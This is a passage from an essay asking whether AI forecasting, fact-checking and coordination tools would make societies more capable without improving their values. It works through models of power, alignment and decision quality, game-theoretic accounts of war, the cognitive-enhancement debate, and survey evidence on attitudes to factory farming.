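# Whether better collective reasoning makes a society more capable without making it more moral

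## What collective epistemics, competence and values mean here

Collective epistemics is how well a group or society forms accurate, shared beliefs and uses them in its decisions. A country does well at it when, for example, its health ministry knows roughly how fast an epidemic is spreading, newspapers report about the same figure, and the government acts on it. Researchers who study the social effects of artificial intelligence have proposed AI tools to improve this ability, including forecasting systems, fact-checkers and mediators for negotiations. Such tools would probably make a society better at achieving its goals, but it is much less clear that they would lead it to choose better goals. Even people who favour the tools disagree about how much that matters.

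Suppose a company sells the same AI forecasting service to a public-health agency and a secret police force. The agency asks how likely a measles outbreak is in a certain district before March. The service turns this into a precise question, looks up how often comparable clusters of cases have spread, searches the news and the agency's own records, and returns a probability. With this forecast, the agency sends vaccine two weeks earlier than it otherwise would have, and fewer children fall ill. The secret police ask how likely more than 10,000 people are to join a demonstration on Friday, and where support for it is growing. They get equally good answers and arrest the organisers on Thursday. The service has made both customers better at their work.

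Competence, which rose in both cases, is how effectively an actor achieves its aims, whatever they are. It consists of accurate beliefs, good decisions, and coordination with others. Values are what an actor ultimately aims at, including whose interests it counts and how much. Lukas Finnveden, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), describes a society with excellent epistemic processes as one where the people or AI systems making important decisions have informed, unbiased beliefs that draw on as much of the evidence as is practical. This description doesn't include aims, so a well-informed secret police force meets it.

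A tool can improve one part of competence without improving the others. Suppose the service forecasts a 70% chance of an outbreak in a border district. The health agency's beliefs are now more accurate, but its budget rules forbid it to release vaccine until doctors have confirmed a set number of cases, so it waits, and its decision is no better than last year's. The agency across the border has spare doses, but the two have no agreement on sharing them, and the forecast doesn't create one. If the health agency has never regarded the seasonal workers camped outside the town as its responsibility, an accurate estimate of how many will fall ill won't by itself make it care about them. The reverse can happen too. A good mediation system might help the two agencies reach a vaccine-sharing deal in an afternoon, but the deal could be based on a wrong guess about where the disease is heading.

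People who try to improve governments and other large organisations make a similar distinction between decision quality and value-alignment. Decision quality is how well an institution's choices serve its own goals. Value-alignment is how far those goals agree with the general good (the term doesn't refer here to aligning AI systems with human intentions). *Disentangling "improving institutional decision-making"* (Lizka V, 2021) uses this distinction to divide attempts at improvement into two kinds. Value-neutral improvement raises decision quality without changing anyone's aims or selecting whom to help, as when someone builds a general forecasting tool. Value-oriented improvement either changes an institution's aims or raises decision quality only where the aims are already good. *Improving the future by influencing actors' benevolence, intelligence, and power* (MichaelA and JustinShovelain,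 2020) proposes judging any intervention by its effect on each of the three qualities in its title. Power should be considered separately because the same gain in foresight matters far more in an army than in a village council.

Competence and values are harder to separate in real institutions than in theory. A hospital chain may have its patients' health as its official purpose and still overcharge them. If someone brings its conduct into line with its charter, its decision quality has gone up if we read its aims from its documents, but its values have changed if we read them from its behaviour, which is usually the better guide. Bad values can also damage competence directly, as when an official despises a minority, never listens to its members, and so gets the facts about them wrong. Competence and values are still distinct, but they may change together in practice, and how often they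 do is a matter for evidence.

### The tools

Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how humanity might handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, published a series of design sketches between December 2025 and April 2026. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) introduces the series and gives an overview of the tools at issue. Each sketch describes software that present or near-future AI could run. A few of the ideas have early prototypes, but this doesn't establish how well any of them work.

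Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) on collective epistemics describes tools that help readers judge what to trust. The social network X attaches a correcting note to a post when readers from across the political spectrum find the note helpful. Forethought would have AI systems write such notes for pages anywhere on the internet and predict which ones a broad range of readers would accept, so that notes appear before false claims spread. Another tool would underline misleading rhetoric and citations that misrepresent the cited work. A third would collect a public figure's past statements, sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises, and score each against primary sources or later events. The sketches also include tests for AI systems, one of which swaps the name of the company or party in a question and checks whether the answer changes. The most ambitious sketch would let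 a reader trace any claim through its citations back to the original data.

These tools are meant for the general public, but their cost affects who would get them first. Forethought estimates that a good AI-written note would cost roughly one to ten cents per post, which is trivial for a post with thousands of readers. Running the rhetoric checker over everything one person reads would cost at least a dollar an hour, and possibly a hundred times that, so the early customers Forethought has in mind are people like journalists, legislative staff and peer reviewers.

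Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) describes decision aids for individuals, which it calls "angels-on-the-shoulder". A recommender system would select for what the user still thinks is worthwhile days later, rather than what holds their attention now. A briefing system, like a chief of staff, would set out the options, who has a stake in each, and what nobody knows yet. A tutor would build courses around the gaps in someone's knowledge. A coach would ask probing questions and help a person separate what they want from what they think they ought to want. A "guardian angel" would warn the user when they are about to do something they may seriously regret.

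The forecasting service in the opening case is one of several tools for strategic awareness. In its *Design sketches* (2026) on these tools, Forethought expects governments, companies and other organisations to use them more than individuals, because they take time to use well and may need a lot of computing power. Another of the tools is automated scenario planning. A user who wonders what would happen if California seceded would describe the situation, and AI models would play the main actors while another model acted as game master. After hundreds of runs, the system would report which outcomes were common and which factors decided them. A third tool would automate open-source intelligence, which means working out from public information what an actor is doing and why. Forethought warns that these tools could empower unsavoury actors as much as society at large, or more. Its best guess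 is still that they would do good overall, though it presents this as a judgement call to revisit.

Epistemic tools are AI systems that help people find out what is true or likely, such as forecasters, fact-checkers and research assistants. Coordination tools help people reach, monitor and keep agreements. In the sketches, an AI facilitator interviews each member of a group privately, maps where they agree, and proposes next steps until it finds one that most members can accept. AI delegates bargain for the parties they represent through a neutral mediator. An AI arbitrator settles disputes cheaply enough that small contracts become worth signing. The hardest to build is the confidential auditor, which would inspect one party's secret records, tell the other party whether the first is keeping its word, and then delete the data. Firms, governments and communities could all use these tools,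 and so could a cartel. Even an agreement that all parties negotiated in good faith can harm outsiders, meaning people who are affected by it but have no say in it.

Nearly everything on this list affects beliefs, decisions or coordination. The coach is the main exception, since a person who thinks hard about what they want may end up wanting something else, which may or may not be an improvement.

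### What "better values" could mean

Forecasts can be scored once the outcome is known, but there is no comparable test for values. Suppose a government moves a tenth of its welfare budget from its own poor to much poorer people abroad. Someone who thinks every person counts equally sees moral progress. Someone who thinks a state owes its first duty to its citizens sees a betrayal, and more facts about the budget may not settle their disagreement. A claim that a tool "improves values" therefore means little without a stated standard for what counts as an improvement.

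One standard is the person's own, after reflection. Someone's values improve when they come closer to what that person would accept after thinking carefully, with good information and without being manipulated. The personal decision aids aim at roughly this. The software company does not have to pick a moral theory for its customers, and one can roughly test the standard by asking people weeks later whether they stand by what they did. But a secret policeman may reflect for a month and stand by everything he did. Forethought grants that people can make decisions they endorse that are "bad for the world", but leans toward the view that it is better overall if people decide well by their own standards. Reflection can also go wrong, as when a group talks itself into something monstrous one plausible step at a time. Finnveden hopes that AI could help by forecasting which procedures of deliberation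 will go wrong, but someone still has to define what counts as going wrong.

On the other reading, values improve when they move closer to an outside standard, which applies whether or not the person accepts it. The usual candidate is wider concern for others, which means giving weight to the interests of more of those affected by one's actions, such as foreigners, future generations or animals. MichaelA and JustinShovelain's "benevolence" is a standard of this sort, since it measures how well an actor's values fit the goal of improving the long-term future. On this reading the contented secret policeman has not improved at all, and most people would surely agree. But somebody must choose the standard. A moral realist, who believes that there are moral truths independent of anyone's opinion, can say that the right standard is the true one, while everyone else has to accept that theirs is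 a choice. Even "wider concern" is less neutral than it sounds, because a campaigner for embryos and a campaigner for insects both extend concern to more beings but may want quite different laws.

The two readings would lead to the same verdict if careful reflection led everybody to the same, correct view. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* asks whether something like this would happen among people with power, under reasonably good conditions. This would require several things, each of which can fail separately. Most of these people would have to reach the same view. The view would have to be accurate, since people can agree on a mistake. They would also have to care enough to act on it, since an interrogator can recognize that torture is wrong and still keep the job for the pension.

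Until someone shows that reflection leads people to meet the outside standard, we have to state which reading each piece of evidence about values bears on. If users of an AI coach still approve of their choices after a month, that is evidence of reflective endorsement, but not that they treat anyone else better. If volunteers give more to distant strangers after a discussion, that is evidence of wider concern, but it leaves open whether they would stand by the gift on reflection. In both kinds of study, researchers can also mistake a change in beliefs for a change in values. A woman who stops eating fish after learning that they feel pain may not have changed her values, because she may already have been against causing pain. The effect on the fish is the same either way, but the distinction matters a great deal for any claim that better reasoning changes what people ultimately care about.

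### The question

Competence never rises equally for everyone, because some people get the tools before others and use them better. Forethought's 2026 essay *AI for epistemics* leaves open whether good outcomes depend more on improving everyone's grasp of what is true or on helping the clearest thinkers see even more clearly. People can also dispute which outcomes are good, for the reasons above, though human extinction or a war that neither side wanted would be bad by practically any standard. Forethought concedes that "very deep value disagreements" might remain in a world that had all of its tools.

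The question is whether a general rise in competence does more good than harm if values stay the same, and whether they would stay the same. Some worry that competence strengthens whatever aims people already have, so the secret police gain along with the health agency, and outsiders may be harmed. Others, including Finnveden, reply that most of the risk of the very worst outcomes comes from unforced errors, which are bad outcomes that almost none of the powerful actors wanted and that better judgement would have avoided. On this view, competence helps even if nobody becomes kinder. A more hopeful reply is that values would improve, because people who understand the world and one another better come to want better things. Still others would rather not rely on a general rise in competence. They would choose which tools to build and who gets them, hoping for differential progress, which means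 advancing protective knowledge or technology faster than the dangerous kind.

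## The argument that competence serves harmful aims as well as good ones

If a health agency and a secret police force can buy the same forecasts, the net effect on society depends on how much power each has, how good or bad its aims are, and how much the forecasts improve its decisions. People who worry about a general rise in competence think the harm could easily outweigh the benefit.

The argument goes back at least to Aristotle, who in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics* separates cleverness, the ability to reach whatever goal one has set, from practical wisdom, which also requires that the goal be good. Kant remarks near the start of the *Groundwork* that coolness makes a scoundrel more dangerous. Bertrand Russell applied the worry to whole societies in *Icarus* (1924), where he feared that science would increase the power of dominant groups rather than make people happy.

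### Aims multiplied by ability

Lizka V's 2021 essay, which distinguished value-neutral from value-oriented improvement, also contains a rough formula for the good that an institution does:

benefit = value-alignment × decision quality × other factors

Value-alignment is positive when the institution's aims fit the general good, negative when they conflict with it, and zero when they make no difference. A well-meaning charity that wastes its money could do much more good if it made better decisions. A company that wants only to open giant factory farms does more damage when its managers make good decisions. The essay also allows for negative decision quality, as with an animal-welfare group so clumsy that it turns the public against animals. Giving that group better aims could make things worse, though Lizka V guesses that such institutions are rare and don't last long.

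MichaelA and JustinShovelain think that increasing an actor's intelligence, which for them includes knowledge, foresight and the ability to coordinate, does good only if the actor is above some threshold of benevolence. Below that threshold it does harm, and the effect in either direction is larger when the actor has more power. They still consider it safer to increase an actor's intelligence than its power. A kind but misguided politician who learns more may notice her mistake, whereas winning more votes would only help her go in the wrong direction faster.

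With power in the formula, we can work out what a general rise in competence would do. Suppose each actor has a share of all power, *p*, an alignment, *a*, between −1 and +1, and a decision quality, *q*. The total benefit to society is then the sum of *p × a × q* over all actors. If everyone's decision quality rises by the same amount, *d*, the total changes by *d* times the sum of *p × a*, which is the average alignment weighted by power. An equal rise therefore helps only if this average is above zero, however competent the actors were beforehand.

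If everyone instead becomes better at making decisions by the same percentage, say 10%, the net good or harm they do also grows by 10%. A society whose institutions do more good than harm today would do even more good, and one whose institutions do more harm than good would get worse.

Suppose that benign actors hold 90% of the power and have an alignment of +0.2, because they mostly look after themselves and do some good along the way. Harmful actors hold the other 10% and have an alignment of −1. For each one-unit rise in everyone's decision quality, the benign actors add 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and the harmful ones subtract 0.1 × 1 = 0.10, so society gains 0.08. But if the harmful actors' decision quality rises more than 1.8 times as much as the benign actors', society loses. Each row after the first in this table changes one assumption.

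| Assumption | Good added | Harm added | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups gain equally | 0.18 | 0.10 | +0.08 |
| Harmful actors gain 1.8 times as much | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Harmful actors gain twice as much | 0.18 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| Benign actors have an alignment of only +0.1 | 0.09 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Harmful actors hold 20% of the power | 0.16 | 0.20 | −0.04 |

These numbers are invented, and nobody could measure a real institution's alignment to one decimal place. But small changes in them reverse the result, so it isn't enough to point out that most actors mean no harm.

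Lizka V finds it plausible that the typical institution does some good, since institutions exist to benefit somebody and few set out to hurt anyone. Many also contribute to economic growth while pursuing private aims. One reader thought her sketch, which seemed to show almost a third of institutions doing net harm, was too gloomy and suggested about a tenth. She replied that this was probably right. Even so, a few institutions could do enough harm to outweigh the mild good of all the rest. Her candidates are industrial farming and gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen in ways that may make it more dangerous. She knew of no analysis that ruled out the possibility of harm on that scale, and she concluded that anyone who proposes to improve decisions should explain why the improvement would favour institutions with good aims, or would make aims better too.

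### Would harmful actors gain more?

An actor without scruples can use every method that an honest actor can, as well as illegal and cruel ones. A builder who will do anything to win a contract can submit the best bid or bribe the official, while an honest competitor can only bid. The briber therefore has more options to compare when he uses a planning tool. This means he is never worse placed than his rival, but the tool doesn't necessarily improve his chances by more, and may improve them by less. A dictator who can already arrest anyone he suspects, for example, probably has less use for a forecast of unrest than an elected government that must win people over in advance.

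The police can buy the same tools as criminals. If detectives get better at tracing bribes as fast as dishonest builders get better at hiding them, the builders' advantage won't grow. This is somewhat reassuring about fraudsters and gangs, but not about secret police, because no one else polices them where they operate.

Harmful projects that need many people also have trouble keeping secrets. Suppose each participant in a plot independently has a 2% chance of talking to a journalist. A plot with ten participants stays secret about 82% of the time, and one with a hundred only about 13%. Tools that work best when many people contribute their judgement should therefore suit honest groups better than conspiracies. Small cells of fanatics are an exception, because their members rarely defect. AI systems could create a larger exception, because a plotter who gets his analysis from one needs fewer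 analysts who might talk, unless its developers have built it to refuse.

Some harmful groups may reject tools that pool many people's judgements. A domineering leader has good reason to ban a system in which his deputies can record a 70% chance that his invasion will fail, and he then goes without its benefits. But he would gladly accept a forecast that goes to him alone, and he might come to like the pooled estimate if he can use it to silence a lone dissenter.

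#### Whether harm is easier than benefit

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu warned about cognitive enhancement, meaning drugs, genetic changes and other biomedical ways of improving memory and reasoning. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes their five main claims. Persson and Savulescu argue that causing great harm is much easier than doing equally great good, and that scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, allows ever smaller groups to harm millions. In a population as large as ours, they say, some people will want to do so. They also claim that moral enhancement strong enough to prevent this won't be possible soon. They conclude that until it exists, scientific progress is "in one respect for the worse" and speeding it up increases the danger.

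The claim about population size is hard to dispute. If only one person in a hundred million wanted to use a weapon of mass destruction, about eighty such people would be alive today. Harris mostly disputes the claim that doing harm is easier than doing good. Persson and Savulescu's example was the Virginia Tech shooting of 2007, in which one man killed 32 people within minutes, and they wrote that one can almost never save 32 lives as quickly. Harris calls this absurd. Someone who raises a fire alarm in a school may save more, and in December 2009 a passenger, Jasper Schuringa, overpowered a man who was trying to blow up an airliner carrying 290 people.

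In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) argue that chances to save many lives are rare and that a rescuer can't create them, since the lives must already be in danger. Most drivers could kill several people by ploughing into a crowd on any day, but few ever get the chance to save as many. More generally, they argue, a life depends on many conditions holding at once. A killer needs to remove only one of them, whereas a rescuer who restores one still depends on all the others. They apply the same reasoning to humanity as a whole, since a doomsday weapon could permanently end worthwhile life on Earth, but stopping one attacker doesn't prevent later attacks.

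Persson and Savulescu's comparison of spreading and preventing smallpox bears more directly on competence, because it involves knowledge. Smallpox killed 300 million people in the twentieth century, and the World Health Organization's eradication programme took ten years and had to cover every country. Persson and Savulescu think that someone who released a modified virus in every major airport could kill as many people much faster. They add that English settlers spread smallpox to Aboriginal Australians and American Indians by handing out infected blankets, while protecting people required a vaccine, which took sophisticated research to develop.

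I find this convincing as an argument that harm is easier than benefit, but we also need to know whether *extra* competence helps attackers more than defenders, and the example is partly evidence that it doesn't. If a blanket is enough to spread smallpox, better reasoning helps the attacker little and the vaccine researcher a great deal. Extra competence helps attackers most when lack of skill is all that stops them, as it may be with someone who wants to design a new pathogen. The imbalance should therefore vary from tool to tool. An AI tutor in laboratory methods could enable someone to commit mass killing, whereas a forecast of next year's wheat harvest almost certainly couldn't. MichaelA and JustinShovelain likewise suggest that one might safely improve a self-interested army's understanding of global priorities, but not of biotechnology.

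#### Fenton's reply

Fenton (2010), in *The perils of failing to enhance*, objects that moral enhancement, the remedy Persson and Savulescu propose, depends on the scientific progress they fear. Scientists would have to make major advances before they could improve anyone's morals biologically, and better cognition would speed up those advances. Persson and Savulescu had acknowledged that moral enhancement needs a lot more science. Holding back cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement arrives would therefore delay both.

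Fenton also thinks they got the stakes wrong. They compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain, which only someone "almost crazy" would enter. Fenton replies that the gain is small only for people who already live well. Someone who struggles with disease or crop failure could gain enormously. Refusing the lottery isn't safe either, because humanity may need better scientists to survive a threat that already exists. Her example is climate change, which she treats as a possible threat to human survival. That is an extreme case, but a natural pandemic would illustrate the same point.

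Persson and Savulescu say they never wanted to halt cognitive enhancement, since the search for moral enhancement might need it. They would pursue both and direct some of the research that cognitive enhancement speeds up towards moral enhancement. But they hold that technological progress has been bad on balance since about the middle of the twentieth century, when it gave states the means to end life on Earth, and will remain so until people can handle those means responsibly. Harris would rather rely on cognitive enhancement, because it could help against almost any threat. Much of the remaining dispute is about which should come first. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2022), would let researchers who work on moral enhancement have cognitive enhancement first. Once safe moral enhancement existed, members of the public who wanted cognitive enhancement would have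 to accept moral enhancement too. Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, doubt that the two aims can be separated.

Fenton's reply succeeds against anyone who would hold back competence until morals improve. It is less reassuring about what a more competent society would do, because a society able to develop moral enhancement may not want it. If the people who fund research would rather have better weapons and longer lives for themselves, faster science will help them get those instead. The same problem applies to tools for collective reasoning. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* (2020) describes Persson and Savulescu's concern as a gap between humanity's collective cognitive abilities and its collective moral ones. A parliament could use excellent forecasts to work out how to make its decisions fairer, but only if enough of its members wanted to.

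#### Groups that think they are in the right

Some of the most dangerous users may be ordinary people who are sure that their cause is good, rather than criminals or lone killers. For example, the members of a militia may believe that the neighbouring people plan to wipe them out. They don't need to hide their aims from one another, so leaks are mostly not a problem. They can pool their forecasts in open meetings, use an AI mediator to settle their internal quarrels, and then attack more effectively than before, which most of them would regard as a moral achievement.

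Persson and Savulescu think that humans evolved a sense of justice mainly for use within their own group. They suspect that anti-racism often hides xenophobia, which can turn violent when resources run short, and they cite Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. Harris is more hopeful. He argues that prejudice is usually based on false beliefs, which education can correct, and he credits education, law and public disapproval with a dramatic reduction in racism over the previous hundred years. Persson and Savulescu agree that correcting beliefs helps, but they think that some hostility remains even after people learn that it has no basis.

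If Harris is even partly right, an epistemic tool, such as a research assistant, would remove the militia's main reason to fight if it showed members that the neighbours had no such plan. A coordination tool, such as a mediator that only helped them agree on a date for the attack, would leave that reason in place.

#### Tools that favour honest users

Some tools might help benign actors more than harmful ones. In a comment on MichaelA and JustinShovelain's essay, Carl Shulman gives the example of rigorous, reproducible science. It brings prestige to researchers whose results are real, and its norms make it harder for them to use that prestige to promote false results. He recommends giving extra weight to such "asymmetric tools", which he says include debate and betting. But tools that favor truth help good causes only to the extent that bad causes depend on error. A betting market rewards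 anyone with accurate beliefs, including a secret policeman who correctly predicts the size of a demonstration.

Benign institutions might also get the tools sooner. Lizka V doubts this because she knows of efficient organisations that seem extremely harmful and kind ones that are slow to change. A reader of her essay replied that new tools spread through professional networks, and well-meaning people were disproportionately adopting the forecasting site Metaculus. That may well be true of early users, but their advantage would shrink once everyone had access.

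None of these writers estimates how much harmful actors would gain relative to others. The ratio could be below 1 for a fact-checker and far above 1.8 for a tool that helps people design pathogens. I don't think the arguments even establish which group would gain more from a general rise in competence.

### Weak points in the model

The formula gives each institution a single alignment score, but real institutions don't have one. A meat company feeds its customers cheaply, pays its workers and keeps its animals in misery. Whether its score is positive or negative depends on how much weight one gives to animals. Better decisions could also make an economy richer, leading people to eat more meat and burn more fuel, and so do more harm without becoming less kind.

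Alignment also varies between tasks. A government may run its flood defences for everybody's benefit while its interior ministry persecutes a minority. Its average alignment score might be positive, but a tool that improved only the ministry's surveillance would still do harm. We would have to score each kind of decision separately and ask which ones the tool improves, which would make the model more accurate but much harder to use.

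The formula also treats an institution as if it had one mind. MichaelA and JustinShovelain note that a company's main goal may not be the main goal of any of its directors or employees. In the discussion of their essay, EdoArad suggests counting incentives as part of benevolence, since in large organisations they may influence behaviour more than anyone's morals do. An improvement that looks value-neutral from outside can also change what an institution pursues, by changing who wins arguments inside it. For example, a planning system might let a railway's finance department show exactly what each safety measure costs, while the engineers have no comparable way to show how many accidents they have prevented. The finance department would then probably win more arguments, and the railway would become less safe although nobody's values had changed. A system that kept a record of the engineers'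 warnings might have the opposite effect.

The shares of power won't stay fixed either, because better decisions help governments win wars and companies win customers. Power should gradually move to whoever uses the tools best. In the worked example, harmful actors' share of power would only have to grow from a tenth to a little over a sixth for an equal rise in competence to do net harm. Lizka V thinks improving decisions could have enormous effects by determining which institutions survive, but that it would be very hard to predict these effects, perhaps even whether they would be good or bad.

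The good or harm one actor can do also depends on what others can do, so good and harm can't simply be added up. A health agency that detects outbreaks sooner reduces the damage an attacker can do with a given virus, so part of the agency's gain offsets the attacker's. When two rival armies both improve, their gains may cancel out entirely and leave both countries poorer.

Finally, harm may grow faster than competence. A plotter who gets nine-tenths of the way to a working pathogen kills nobody, but finishing it could kill millions. Suppose that everyone's decision quality is 1 today and that the good done is 0.18 × *q*, as before, but that the harm is now 0.10 × *q*². The good still exceeds the harm by 0.08. However, once decision quality passes 0.9, each further improvement adds more harm than good, and at 1.8 the net benefit is zero. A society could therefore be doing well on balance today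 and still lose from the next improvement. Good may also grow faster than competence, since a vaccine that is nine-tenths finished protects nobody, and we don't know which effect is stronger.

### Ways out of the argument

One can accept the formula and still welcome better collective reasoning. If a nuclear war would ruin the harmful actors along with everyone else, nearly all of them have positive alignment on that question, and better judgement would help no matter who had it. Alignment might rise with competence, if the militia's members came to want different things as they understood their neighbours better. Developers could also make the gains unequal on purpose, for instance by refusing to sell to the secret police.

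## The argument that most catastrophes are mistakes

The health minister and the chief of the secret police want different things, but neither wants to die in a nuclear war. In a 2024 essay for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden says he thinks most of the risk of human extinction comes from unforced errors, and that the same holds for AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. The vast majority of powerful people want neither outcome, but he thinks many of them underestimate how likely a takeover is. If he expected them to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it, his own estimate of the risk would more than halve, even if nobody became kinder. (Someone is well calibrated if the things they call 20% likely happen about a fifth of the time.)

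This is one person's judgement, and nobody can check it against a record of past takeovers. But we can test the reasoning behind it by asking why bad outcomes happen. Some are mistakes that every party regrets. Others are conflicts, in which each party acts sensibly given what the others are doing and they all lose. In the rest, the decision-makers benefit and the harm falls on outsiders whose interests they ignore.

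### A mistake: the false alarm

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve far more than five, and he reported the warning as a false alarm. He was right. The system had detected sunlight reflected off clouds.

A commander could easily have misjudged the chance that an alarm was real. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given night is one in 100,000, the warning system detects 99% of real attacks, and it gives a false alarm one night in a thousand. Over 100,000 nights there will be about a hundred false alarms and one real attack, so an alarm means only about a 1% chance of attack. A commander who remembers only that the system catches 99% of attacks may think he is almost certainly under attack. If an equally reliable, separate radar then shows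 nothing, the chance falls to about one in 10,000.

The commander would launch if he were nearly sure that missiles were coming, but not if he thought the chance was one in 10,000, because launching would start the war he fears. So as long as he wants his own country to survive, correcting his belief changes his decision, even if he doesn't care about Americans and the two governments have no treaty.

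### A conflict: the arms race

Now suppose that two countries are each deciding whether to build a new missile force. Building costs 3 units. If only one country builds, it gains an advantage worth 5 units and its rival loses 5. If both build, neither gains an advantage. The table lists country A's result first and country B's second.

| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −5, +2 |
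| **A builds** | +2, −5 | −3, −3 |

If B refrains, A does better by building (+2 rather than 0). If B builds, A still does better by building (−3 rather than −5). B reasons the same way, so both build and both end up 3 units poorer. Neither has misjudged anything, and each would still build if it could perfectly forecast the other's decision.

An agreement can help if the countries can check that both are keeping it. Suppose inspectors have an 80% chance of catching a cheat early enough for the other country to build too. Cheating then yields +2 a fifth of the time and −3 otherwise, for an average of −2, while keeping the agreement yields 0. With these numbers, any chance of detection above 40% makes cheating the worse choice. The countries remain as selfish as before, but better forecasts alone are not enough. They also need a coordination tool, such as a confidential auditor.

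### Why countries fight wars they would rather avoid

Wars can result from both mistakes and conflicts, and it can be hard to tell the two apart. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argues that because war is costly, two countries should normally be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. He gives the example of two countries dividing $100. Either can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything. War is therefore worth $30 to each, so any split that gives each country more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting.

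Overconfidence can eliminate these deals. If each country is certain it will win, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. Even 75% confidence on each side is too much, because each then expects $55 from war. If the two have the same evidence and disagree only because they reasoned badly about it, a good forecasting system that both trust would make a deal possible again.

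Countries often have secrets, though. In 1904, Russian leaders were confident that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan knew more about its own army and had better intelligence on Russia's. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it announced that its forces were good, and explaining its plans would have made them less likely to work.

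Countries also hide how willing they are to fight. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning changed little, because a Russia that meant to back down would have said the same. Fearon proves in his bargaining model that if a country loses nothing by making a threat, the other side makes the same demand whatever it hears, and the risk of war doesn't change. Mobilising troops is more convincing, but it can also bring war closer.

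Well-calibrated beliefs don't solve this problem. In the $100 example, suppose that A knows the odds of victory but not what war would cost B. There is a 60% chance that war would cost B $40, in which case B would accept as little as $11. Otherwise war would cost B $10, and B would fight rather than take less than $40. A can safely demand $59. If it demands $89, it gets that sum 60% of the time and otherwise fights a war worth $30 to it, for an average of about $65. A government that cares only about its own expected gains will make the larger demand and accept a 40% risk of war. Its beliefs are well calibrated, but it doesn't know B's actual costs, and B can't credibly reveal them because B would claim to be tough either way. Open-source intelligence might sometimes reveal those costs without B's help, and an auditor whom both sides trusted could confirm a country's strength without disclosing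 its plans, but neither method could easily establish what losses a cabinet would accept.

In other cases the countries know everything relevant and still fight, because they can't trust each other to keep a deal. Fearon calls these commitment problems. One arises when striking first brings a large advantage. If whoever attacks first has an 80% chance of winning the $100, a surprise attack is worth $60 to either country after costs. A deal would have to give each country at least $60 to remove the temptation, which is impossible with only $100 to divide.

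A commitment problem also arises when one country is gaining power. It may promise to be moderate once it is stronger, but its rival knows it will then be able to demand more. The rival may attack now to avoid the peace terms it would eventually have to accept, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power in roughly this way, although Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war. Better information could do harm here, because a declining country that hasn't noticed its decline has no reason to attack, and an accurate forecast would give it one. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's account to a state that is about to develop superintelligent AI, and argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

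Some disputes, such as which prince should get a throne, seem impossible to compromise on because the prize can't be divided. Fearon thinks payments or concessions on other issues could usually compensate the side that gives way, and Powell (2006) argues that these cases are commitment problems too.

So better information prevents wars that come from misreading shared evidence. It prevents wars that come from secrets only if someone can uncover or verify the secrets without relying on the rival's word. It doesn't solve commitment problems, which require inspections, guarantees, or weapons that are less useful for a first strike. Epistemic tools could still help a lot, because real leaders reason worse than the ones in the model. A rational leader whose opponent refuses to back down should suspect that the opponent is stronger than expected and lower his estimate of his own chance of winning.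 Fearon knew of no clear case of a leader doing this in an international crisis.

### A cost to outsiders: factory farming

Suppose keeping hens in cages cuts the cost of a dozen eggs by a dollar. The farmer keeps 40 cents of that and the shopper saves 60. Both are better off, but the hen spends her life without room to spread her wings. A better forecast of demand would help the farmer waste fewer eggs, and a better contract with the supermarket might let him build another shed. The hen gains from neither, since nobody needs her consent. If the farmer and the shopper don't care about her, they haven't made a mistake by their own standards.

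But if shoppers would object once they knew how the hens live, then part of the problem is a mistake. Faunalytics' *Public Acceptability Of Standard U.S. Animal Agriculture Practices* (2025) gives this idea some support. Between 71% and 85% of US adults called each of the standard practices described to them unacceptable, with battery cages the highest at 85%. Yet about 60% of the country's laying hens live in such cages, and 99% of all its farmed animals live on factory farms. Faunalytics does research for animal advocates and designed the survey to provide evidence for lawsuits, but that probably doesn't explain majorities this large.

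Many people do know very little about factory farming. *Chewing it over*, a report on British attitudes to meat, cites a 2022 survey in which 74% of Britons said they knew nothing about industrial meat production. Social Change Lab's *Knowledge and attitudes to factory farming practices in the UK and US* found large gaps in what people knew about common practices, and that those who knew more were more strongly opposed. Learning the facts may have turned them against factory farming, but people who already care about animals are also more likely to read about how they are farmed.

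Some people prefer not to find out. Bell, Norwood and Lusk (2017), in *Are consumers wilfully ignorant about animal welfare?*, surveyed 1,000 people in Oklahoma and let them choose between seeing a picture of how farmers house pregnant pigs and a blank screen. About a third chose the blank screen. A similar share said they would rather not know how farmers raise pigs, although Lusk, in *When Consumers Don't Want to Know*, notes that the figure ranged from 24% to 44% depending on the wording. The Pig Site's *Are consumers wilfully ignorant about animal welfare?* (2017) reports that, of those who preferred not to know, 81% agreed that they trusted farmers to know best, and 38% agreed that knowing would make them feel guilty about eating pork. Trust in farmers might be an honest mistake, but Lusk points out that consumers may also prefer to believe that farmers know best.

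Finnveden thinks that people often choose to learn the truth when someone presents the choice clearly enough. About two-thirds of respondents in the Oklahoma survey did choose to learn it. The others declined even though the choice could hardly have been clearer, and an AI research assistant wouldn't help people who don't ask it anything.

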